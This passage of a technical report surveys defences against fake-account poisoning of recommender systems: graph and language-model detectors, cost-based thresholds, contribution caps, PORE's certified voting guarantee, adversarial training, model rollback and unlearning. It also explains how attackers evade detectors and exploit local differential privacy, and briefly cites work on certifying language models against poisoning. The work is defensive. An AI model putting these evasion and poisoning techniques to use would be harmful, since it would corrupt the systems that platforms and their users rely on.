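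### Graph networks and language models

A graph neural network can learn such patterns from examples. It starts with a list of numbers for each account and item, then repeatedly combines each list with those of its neighbours in the graph of interactions. After two rounds, an account's list contains information about other accounts that clicked on the same items. An account with an ordinary history may then look suspicious because it clicked on the same items as suspicious accounts. A genuine customer who buys a heavily manipulated product can look suspicious for the same reason.

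Hijacked accounts are harder to identify by their connections because they have real ones. Cao and colleagues compared SynchroTrap's findings with a ranking of Facebook accounts by their friendships. About 80% of the accounts in the app-installation campaigns were in the lowest quarter, but some in the photo campaigns ranked high, probably because attackers preferred well-connected accounts for spreading photos to friends.

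Other detectors use a language model's general knowledge, and Wang and colleagues describe several in their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation. LoRec uses a language model to estimate how likely a user is to be fraudulent, and gives suspicious users less weight in training. LLM4DSR trains a language model to identify interactions that don't fit the rest of a user's history, then replaces them with items the model rates as more suitable. RuleAgent uses a language model to find filtering rules, so the platform doesn't have to run the model on every interaction.

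LLMHD runs a conventional filter first and sends only the difficult cases to a language model, partly to reduce computation. If each of 100 million accounts has a history of 1,000 tokens, reading every history once means processing 100 billion tokens.

These detectors might recognise an unfamiliar attack when its items make no sense together, but an attack can also link items that do. In one attack described earlier, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target a metal clamp, which a real customer might well buy together. Someone who buys fishing line to make jewellery has an odd but genuine history, and replacing that purchase, as LLM4DSR might, would train the recommender on a choice that nobody made.

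Wang and colleagues describe how these methods work but do not compare their error rates. Neither the IndirectAD study nor the AlignPoison study tested a detector based on a language model. At the error rates measured for AlignPoison, the 2015 detector would flag at most about 12,000 fakes and 990,000 genuine users on the platform with 100 million accounts.

### Excluding interactions instead of banning accounts

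A filter with a precision of 49% would be a poor basis for banning people, since 990,000 genuine users would lose their accounts, but it could still be useful for choosing training data. If the platform excludes the flagged accounts' interactions, it loses about 1% of its genuine users' data, while the share of fake accounts in the remaining data falls from 1% to 0.05%.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting against a fake account and $c$ the cost of acting against a genuine one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the account is fake is greater than

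$$\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If excluding a fake account's clicks from training helps the model ten times as much as losing a genuine account's clicks harms it, the platform should exclude the clicks of any account with more than a 9% chance of being fake. If banning a genuine account does 100 times as much harm as banning a fake one does good, the platform should ban only accounts with more than a 99% chance of being fake.

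Excluding interactions from training also suits hijacked accounts, whose owners have done nothing wrong. Of the accounts that Facebook's staff classified in the app-installation campaigns, attackers had taken over 43% through malware and 21% through social engineering (tricking the owner). These percentages would fit a sample of only 14 accounts, so they are rough. SynchroTrap's last step tries to cancel the coordinated actions and keep the owner's own. CopyCatch removed some of an account's likes from the past month and blocked it from liking pages for the next month.

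An attacker also learns from a ban that an account has failed. If the platform silently excludes the account's clicks instead, the attacker has to infer this from the recommendations, which takes longer. But honest users whose clicks are excluded won't know either, so they can't appeal.

Users excluded from training may also get worse recommendations. Fang and colleagues removed flagged users from the recommender altogether and suggested showing them popular items instead. A platform can avoid this by using a flagged user's history as input for their recommendations, or by letting their clicks update their own embedding but not the item embeddings or shared weights.

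#### The bias against unusual users

Excluding a random 1% of genuine users would do little harm, but the filter excludes some groups more often than others. Suppose that a million of the platform's 99 million genuine users connect through shared computers in libraries and internet cafés. Their actions come from the same addresses at similar times, so the filter flags 20% of them. If it flags about 0.8% of the other genuine users, the overall rate is still 1%, even though the model loses a fifth of what it could have learned from the people on shared computers.

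If a filter wrongly excludes data from genuine users, the training loop could make the problem worse. With less data about these users, the model recommends things they don't want, and they may respond by skipping most items or searching for everything themselves. If the filter treats that behaviour as suspicious, it will exclude more of their data next time. Measuring the filter's error rates separately for different groups of users would reveal the problem, but the platform needs to know who belongs to each group and which of them are genuine.

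### Whether attackers can adapt to the filter

The main objection to all these methods is that an attacker can read about a detector and change their behaviour. Attackers have a strong financial incentive to do so. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five services that sold engagement on Instagram, which together earned more than $1 million a month and had organised their activity to evade simple detection. Some sellers of Facebook likes had likewise begun to spread the likes over longer periods and to like popular pages as well.

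The usual reply, that imitating genuine users makes an attack less effective, is convincing when it comes to timing. Cao and colleagues point out that buyers often want a certain number of likes by a deadline, so a provider who spreads them over months offers a less useful service. In a recommender that gives recent data more weight, the earliest fake clicks also lose influence before the last ones arrive.

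It is less convincing for the choice of items. Clicking on popular items hides a fake account, but the same clicks can also help the attack, because they serve as filler that connects the target to real users' tastes. The evidence from IndirectAD is more favourable to the defender, since making its fake profiles harder to detect reduced the attack's effect by almost half.

A mathematical guarantee would settle the matter, and Cao and colleagues offer one. Suppose the detection period contains $w$ time windows and each account can perform at most $L$ actions per window. They prove that the number of actions an attacker can direct at one object without detection is at most

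$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}\, wL,$$

however many accounts the attacker has. The first factor limits the number of accounts. For a week of one-hour windows, $w$ is 168 and the factor is about $2 \times 10^{49}$, so the limit has no practical meaning. With seven one-day windows it would be 35, but longer windows also produce more chance matches between honest users. The true limit may be much lower than the formula suggests, since the proof makes generous assumptions in the attacker's favour, but nobody has calculated it.

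Facebook kept the thresholds of both systems secret, which makes evasion harder, although an attacker can learn something from which accounts get caught. The number of accounts that SynchroTrap caught for page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month and then levelled off at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run out of accounts or paused their attacks. Attackers may also have found ways around the system, and the count would look the same.

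### Privacy protection that also hides attackers

All the filters above need accurate records of what each account did, but some systems avoid collecting such records. Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds random noise to an answer before sending it. The company can estimate totals from many users but can't be sure what any one of them did. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has used such methods in Chrome, Apple in iOS and Microsoft in Windows 10.

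In one simple version, the user picks one of $d$ items. The device reports the true item with probability $p$ and each other item with probability $q$, where

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+d-1}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+d-1}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. If $n$ users report and $c_v$ of the reports name item $v$, the company estimates the true number of users who picked it as

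$$\hat{n}_v = \frac{c_v - nq}{p-q}.$$

With ten music genres and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a jazz fan's device reports jazz 23% of the time and each other genre 8.5% of the time. To correct for the noise, the company has to scale up the differences between the counts. A fake user who skips the noise and always reports jazz therefore adds about 6.2 to the estimated number of jazz fans, while a genuine fan adds one on average. With less privacy, at an $\varepsilon$ of 3, the fake user adds only about 1.5.

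The noise also makes coordination hard to detect. Two people who both like jazz send the same report 11.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two people with different tastes, so one report from each gives almost no evidence of whether they acted alike. A large group that always sends the same report would still stand out, but fake users who let the device add noise look just like genuine ones. Each fake user then has no more influence than a genuine user, so the attacker needs more of them.

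Zhan and colleagues tested a defence called LDPRecover, which estimates how much fake users have added to each count and subtracts it. It worked well against attacks that only inflate counts, but it only slightly reduced the attacker's gain from the team's own attack, which uses fake reports to change the order of items in a ranking. The defence assumes that false reports are spread evenly over the items they support, while the attack concentrates them where a small change moves an item past its neighbour. Giving the defence the exact list of items the attacker wanted to demote helped, but considerable damage remained.

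These tests concern rankings based on total counts, so they don't show how badly the same attack would affect a deep recommender, but individual histories would still be hard to check. A platform could use cryptographic proofs to ensure that devices follow the noise procedure, but these can't show that the original answer was honest. It could also keep accurate records for a few days, screen them, and add noise before storing them for longer. Users would then have to trust the platform with their real activity during those days, which adding noise on the device was meant to avoid.

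## Limiting and undoing the influence of what gets through

Some false interactions will pass every filter. A platform can still limit how far they change the model, and it can repair the model if it discovers them later.

### Caps on what one account contributes

A contribution cap limits how much the model learns from one account. Unlike a rate limit, it doesn't reject anything the user does. If a music service counts at most five plays of a song per listener per week, a program that plays the song 500 times has no more effect on training than a fan who plays it five times.

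A system can also cap an account's total activity. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a recommender with provable limits on the damage fake users can do. They point out that a fake user who rated all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K would add 1.7% to the number of ratings. Capping each user at 106 ratings, the average for genuine users in that dataset, would reduce this to 0.1%.

Each fake user in the attack by Huang and colleagues had only 31 interactions, so a cap on interactions per user wouldn't have affected them unless it was lower than that. A cap of 20 would discard at least four fifths of the genuine ratings, and each fake user could still click on the target item. Caps therefore work against a few very active accounts but do little about hundreds of ordinary-looking ones.

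### Giving suspicious examples less weight

A platform can also train on doubtful interactions at reduced weight. If $\ell_{ui}$ is the model's error on user $u$'s interaction with item $i$, training minimises

$$\sum_{u,i} w_u\, \ell_{ui}, \qquad w_u = 1 - \Pr(u \text{ is fake}).$$

This weight depends on how suspicious an account looks, whereas the reputation-based limits described earlier depend on how useful it has been.

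Suppose 1,000 accounts have clicked on an item. The platform trusts 900 of them, and each of the other 100 has a 50% chance of being fake. If 50 are fake and every click counts equally, 5% of the evidence about the item is false. Excluding all 100 accounts removes the false clicks but also removes those of 50 genuine users. Counting the 100 accounts at half weight reduces the false share to 25 out of 950, or 2.6%, and keeps part of the genuine users' input.

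Weighting helps here because the 900 trusted accounts outweigh the doubtful ones. If only the 100 doubtful accounts had clicked, half the evidence would be false no matter how they were weighted. The weights also depend on a detector. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) notes that methods that detect fake users or reduce their effect on training often need labelled examples or assumptions about how attackers behave.

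### Holding events back

Delaying training on new events gives slower checks time to finish. SynchroTrap's daily comparison of accounts took a few hours, so a platform that held new accounts' events for a day could run a similar check before training on them. A system like Monolith could probably hold events this way without much new infrastructure, because its joiner already keeps features on disk for actions that arrive days late.

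In the ByteDance simulation, updating every five hours instead of every half hour lowered the average AUC by 0.14 percentage points, with every event delayed. If new accounts produce only a small share of events, holding back only theirs should lower AUC less on average, though perhaps not for a live stream.

An attacker can avoid a delay based on account age by buying old accounts. The platform could instead hold back events for any item whose traffic suddenly jumps, but then it would learn late about genuine hits, where fast training is most useful. Either way, a delay only postpones the attack unless the platform uses the time to check something.

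### How PORE limits the votes of fake users

PORE is designed for a platform that knows it has some fake users but can't tell which ones they are. The platform picks $s$ of its $n$ users at random and trains a base recommender on their interactions alone. This recommender suggests one or more items to each of those $s$ users. The platform repeats this many times with new random subsets, and each user's final list contains the $N$ items that the base recommenders suggested to them most often.

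To see why this helps, suppose a service with four genuine users trains a separate recommender on every possible pair of users. Alice belongs to three pairs, and their recommenders vote on what to suggest to her. A fake user creates four new pairs, but only one includes Alice. Her original three recommenders don't change, because they never used the fake user's data. If all three suggest the same film, they outvote the new one three to one, whatever the fake profile contains. Two fake users would still be outvoted three to two, but three could produce a tie.

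In slides that accompany the paper, Jia and colleagues show a similar case with four randomly chosen pairs, one of which includes the fake user. A recommender trained on all the data gives one genuine user the wrong item, but two of that user's three base recommenders suggest the original item, so that item wins the vote.

Recommenders trained on larger subsets of users are better, but those subsets are more likely to include a fake user. Jia and colleagues normally used subsets of 200 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K. For every 100 clean subsets that include a particular genuine user, one fake user creates about 27 new subsets that include both users. Three fake users create 103 such subsets, and ten create about 960. With subsets of 50, ten fake users would create about 70, but each recommender would learn from a quarter as many users.

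### How many items are certain to survive

Jia and colleagues turn this vote count into a guarantee. Let $I_u$ be a set of items that user $u$ likes. In their tests, these are films the user rated but whose ratings the researchers kept out of training. The recommender $\mathcal{T}$ is $(e,r)$-provably robust for this user if

$$\min_{M'} |I_u \cap \mathcal{T}(M',u)| \ge r,$$

where $M'$ can be any dataset that an attacker could produce by adding at most $e$ fake users. At least $r$ of the items then stay on the list whatever the attacker does. The attacker may know all the data and the algorithm, and each fake user may rate every item.

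Suppose Alice's list has two places and each base recommender suggests one film. Without an attack, two films she likes, A and B, get 300 and 250 votes, and their closest rivals, C and D, get 120 and 90. Fake users can add at most 200 votes. With 131 votes, they could put C ahead of B and push B off the list. To remove both A and B, they would have to raise C and D above 300, which would take 392 votes. At least one film Alice likes therefore stays on the list, and $r$ is 1.

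When each base recommender suggests one item, the general condition for a given $r$ is, apart from rounding,

$$\underline{p}_{(r)} > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1} \frac{\overline{P}_c+\sigma}{c}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}.$$

Here $\underline{p}_{(r)}$ is a low estimate of the vote share of the item in $I_u$ with the $r$-th most votes. The attacker has to raise $N-r+1$ rivals above that item, and $\overline{P}_c$ is a high estimate of the combined share of the $c$ weakest of the strongest $N-r+1$ rivals. Fake users can add at most $\sigma$, and the sum is divided by $c$ because the attacker has to split these votes among the $c$ rivals. In Alice's case, with $c = 2$, the right side is (120 + 90 + 200)/2, or 205, which is below A's 300.

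There are too many possible 200-person subsets to train a recommender on each, so Jia and colleagues normally trained 100,000 recommenders and used confidence limits for the vote shares. They chose the limits so that the chance of a wrong guarantee for even one user was at most 0.1%.

### The loss of accuracy and the certified numbers

Voting reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The table shows precision, the share of the ten recommended films that were among the user's hidden ratings.

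| Data and base method | One recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These tests used larger subsets than most of the tests of the guarantee, although Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for other sizes. The greater drawback is the amount of computing, since the platform has to train thousands of recommenders instead of one.

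Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, obtained a stronger guarantee by assuming that each fake user has at most $\tau$ interactions. A contribution cap could enforce this assumption. For each base recommender, their method deletes each user's whole history with probability $p_n$ and each remaining interaction with probability $p_e$. The chance that this removes everything $\rho$ fake users did is

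$$\hat{p} = \left(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\right)^{\rho}.$$

As an invented example, suppose $p_n$ is 0.9, $p_e$ is 0.8 and there are three fake users. The chance is 76% if each has ten interactions and 90% if each has two.

Lai and colleagues compared their method with PORE on MovieLens-100K, using an item-similarity recommender and a limit of ten interactions per fake user. Certified precision is the lowest precision possible under any attack of the given size.

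| Fake users | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

PORE's precision without an attack is lower than in the previous table, probably because Lai and colleagues hid 15% of each user's ratings instead of 25%, so fewer films could count as correct. On average, about two films in a list of ten were correct. Three fake users, 0.3% of the genuine total, reduced the guaranteed number of correct films to 0.56 with PORE and 0.81 with the newer method. These are lower limits, so a real attack might do much less damage.

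### Why the guarantee is hard to use on a large platform

As the number of fake users grows, the guarantee requires smaller subsets and therefore more recommenders. If 1% of all accounts are fake, a subset can include at most 69 users and still have at least an even chance of containing no fake ones. At a share of 0.05%, roughly the ratio at which Mao and colleagues could still promote an item, the limit is about 1,390 users. In PORE, a base recommender serves only the users it trained on. A platform with 100 million accounts would therefore need about 72 million recommenders, each trained on 1,390 users, to give each user 1,000 votes.

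PORE also guarantees only that good items stay on the list, while many platforms need a guarantee that an attacker's item stays off it. Even if nine of ten good items were certain to survive, a seller could still put an item in the tenth place on every list, giving that item a hit ratio of 100%. Jia and colleagues left guarantees against this kind of promotion to future work.

PORE's calculation has to start from clean data, which a live platform may not have. If the platform's log already contains fake users, PORE can limit only the additional damage from new ones.

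No stronger guarantees for recommenders seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports that certified defences against poisoning are still limited to simple schemes, such as training on random subsets, and offers a more general method. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, argue that guarantees designed for classification don't suit models that generate output token by token. The same problem would affect generative recommenders, which produce item identifiers this way.

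### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how the model learns and leaves the data alone. At each step, it looks for the small change $\Delta$ to the embeddings that would most increase the model's error, then trains the model to perform well despite that change:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\Theta+\Delta),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second term. The advantage is that the platform doesn't have to identify fake users or know how they behave. *Improving the Shortest Plank* argues that using the same small change for everyone gives too little protection to the minority of users whom an attack affects. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, therefore adjust its size for each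 user. They report that attacks succeeded 44.92% less often on average than against the best existing defence, and that the underlying model's recommendations improved by 13.84%. Their supporting proofs cover only a simplified recommender with a single item. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the effect of fake users that nobody has detected, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage as PORE does.

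### Why deleting an account is not enough

A platform can delete a fake account it discovers, but the model has already learned from the account's activity. In the invented example at the start of this report, user A's click moved a video's embedding from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.126, 0.909). If A turns out to be fake, the platform can delete the account, which removes A's own embedding, and delete the click from its log. The video's embedding still stays at (0.126, 0.909), so the model predicts a 54.5% probability that user B will click on the video, instead of 54.0%. The NATO centre found that likes from fake accounts can also remain visible after platforms delete the accounts.

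The platform could record the change that A's click made and subtract it later, but this would not fully restore the model. If B had clicked on the video in the meantime, training would have moved B's embedding towards the video's altered embedding. The first number in B's embedding would be 0.706 instead of 0.705, and subtracting A's change from the video would not correct it. After millions of such steps, the false click has slightly affected many parameters that have no direct connection to A.

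### Finding the affected models

Engineers need to know which data a model learned from before they can repair it. For each saved version, they can record the previous version it started from, the part of the interaction log it used and the filters then in force. If fake accounts were active from 3 to 10 March, engineers can use these records to find the last version from before 3 March and every later one that needs repair. When retrieval and ranking models share a training set, as at Meta, engineers have to check all of them.

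Operators can also compare the live model with one trained only on trusted data, such as interactions from accounts with long and ordinary records. If an item ranks eighth for many users in the live model but 4,000th in the trusted one, it deserves a closer look, though it may just be new or popular with a group that has few trusted accounts. Hijacked accounts could also have contaminated the trusted data.

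A platform that uses PORE could also check whether an item is suggested only by the base recommenders trained on certain accounts. If so, those accounts are probably responsible for the recommendation. Ordinary fans could produce the same pattern, so this narrows the search but doesn't prove fraud.

### Going back to an earlier model

The quickest repair is for the platform to roll the model back to a snapshot saved before the attack. Monolith saved daily snapshots in case a parameter server failed. Liu and colleagues expected to need more frequent snapshots but found almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

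That result applies to the failure of a single server, so it doesn't show that a platform can roll back its whole model with little loss. The calculation assumes 1,000 parameter servers, of which one fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses one day's updates for about 15,000 of them. A full rollback would lose a day's updates for all 15 million, and several days' worth if nobody noticed the attack immediately.

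Engineers can recover most of what the model learned from genuine users by removing the false interactions from the log and training the snapshot on everything that remains. This takes time, because new data keep arriving. If the snapshot is $D$ days old and training runs $k$ times as fast as new data arrive, the model catches up after

$$\frac{D}{k-1} \text{ days}.$$

Retraining from an 18-day-old snapshot until the model is up to date takes two days at ten times the normal training speed. The latest snapshot is enough to recover from a broken server, but recovering from an attack may require one that is several weeks old, since about half of the fake accounts in the NATO experiment survived for five weeks. Keeping daily snapshots of a five-terabyte model for 60 days takes 300 terabytes of storage.

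### Unlearning particular accounts

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. *LEGO* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining from scratch without those examples, from approximate unlearning, which estimates their influence and adjusts the parameters to remove it.

A common exact method divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. To remove one user, the platform retrains only the model that used that user's data. The method saves much less work after an attack. If a platform assigns users at random to ten shards and 43 of them are fake, each shard has about a 1% chance of containing no fake users, so the platform will probably have to retrain all ten models.

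*Obliviate* (2026) describes RecEraser, a method that groups similar users and items into the same shard so that each shard's model can still learn from people with related tastes. Fake users who act alike might then end up in the same shard. Removing them would take less computation, but they would also have more influence on that shard's model until the platform found them.

Approximate methods avoid most of the retraining. One family uses influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would change if certain examples disappeared. If $S$ is the set of false examples, the corrected parameters are roughly

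$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta + H^{-1}\sum_{z \in S}\nabla \ell(z,\theta),$$

where $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the error on example $z$ fastest, and $H$ describes how the total error curves around the current parameters. The estimate assumes that training has settled on the parameters with the lowest error. A model that trains continuously never settles for long, so the correction may be less accurate for it.

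Removing an interaction can also affect many other users, as Chen (2025) describes in *Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* for recommenders that work on the graph of users and items. Sharding damages such a graph, and influence functions rely on assumptions that may not hold for complex models. Chen instead trains a separate network to compute corrected parameters from the current ones and a removal request. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, adjust only the users and items near the removed interactions in the graph. They report a 50-fold speed-up over existing methods, with recommendations about as good as those after retraining.

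*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) proposes another method. When a user asks for recommendations, it first trains the model briefly on data from similar users to reduce the influence of poisoned data on that user's results. The method needs no change to normal training, but the extra step would be hard to fit into a service that has only tens of milliseconds to rank its candidates.

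Much of this research deals with privacy requests, for which speed matters more. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, also includes spam. It adds false interactions equal to 1% of the training set, then removes them in batches of 256 fake users. It notes that no privacy rule sets a deadline for removing spam, so a platform can use slower, more exact methods. The platform still has a reason to hurry, because the training loop keeps producing new clicks on the target item until the platform repairs the model or stops recommending the item.

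*Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) extends these tests to generative recommenders. The researchers add a 1% bandwagon attack for one target item, then try to remove the fake users' influence from the model. They also check what happens to items with similar identifiers, which a crude correction could also suppress. They change the model itself rather than block the target from its output, because blocking would hide the item without removing what the model had learned.

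### Clicks from genuine users who saw the target

Even perfect unlearning of every fake account leaves the clicks of genuine users who saw the target because of the attack. In the earlier similarity example, 50 fake users raised the target's similarity to item A from 0.01 to 0.20 and put it above a rival at 0.19. Suppose 60 genuine users of A then clicked on the target. After the platform removes every fake user, the target has 70 users and shares 61 of them with A, so its similarity is

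$$\frac{61}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 70}} \approx 0.23.$$

The target keeps its place above the rival. Retraining from scratch on the cleaned log would give the same result.

A platform could also remove these clicks. With request keys like Monolith's, engineers could identify the clicks that followed a manipulated recommendation and remove only those, keeping clicks by people who searched for the item themselves. But losing the removed clicks would make recommendations worse for any of the 60 users who liked the target.

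The response rate can help the platform decide whether to keep the clicks on the target. If 60 of the 600 people who saw the target clicked, the rate is 10%. If similar items in the same position get 5%, people seem to like the target, and the platform has a good reason to keep their clicks. If 60 of 6,000 clicked, the rate is only 1%, and a model that trains on ignored recommendations will probably correct itself.
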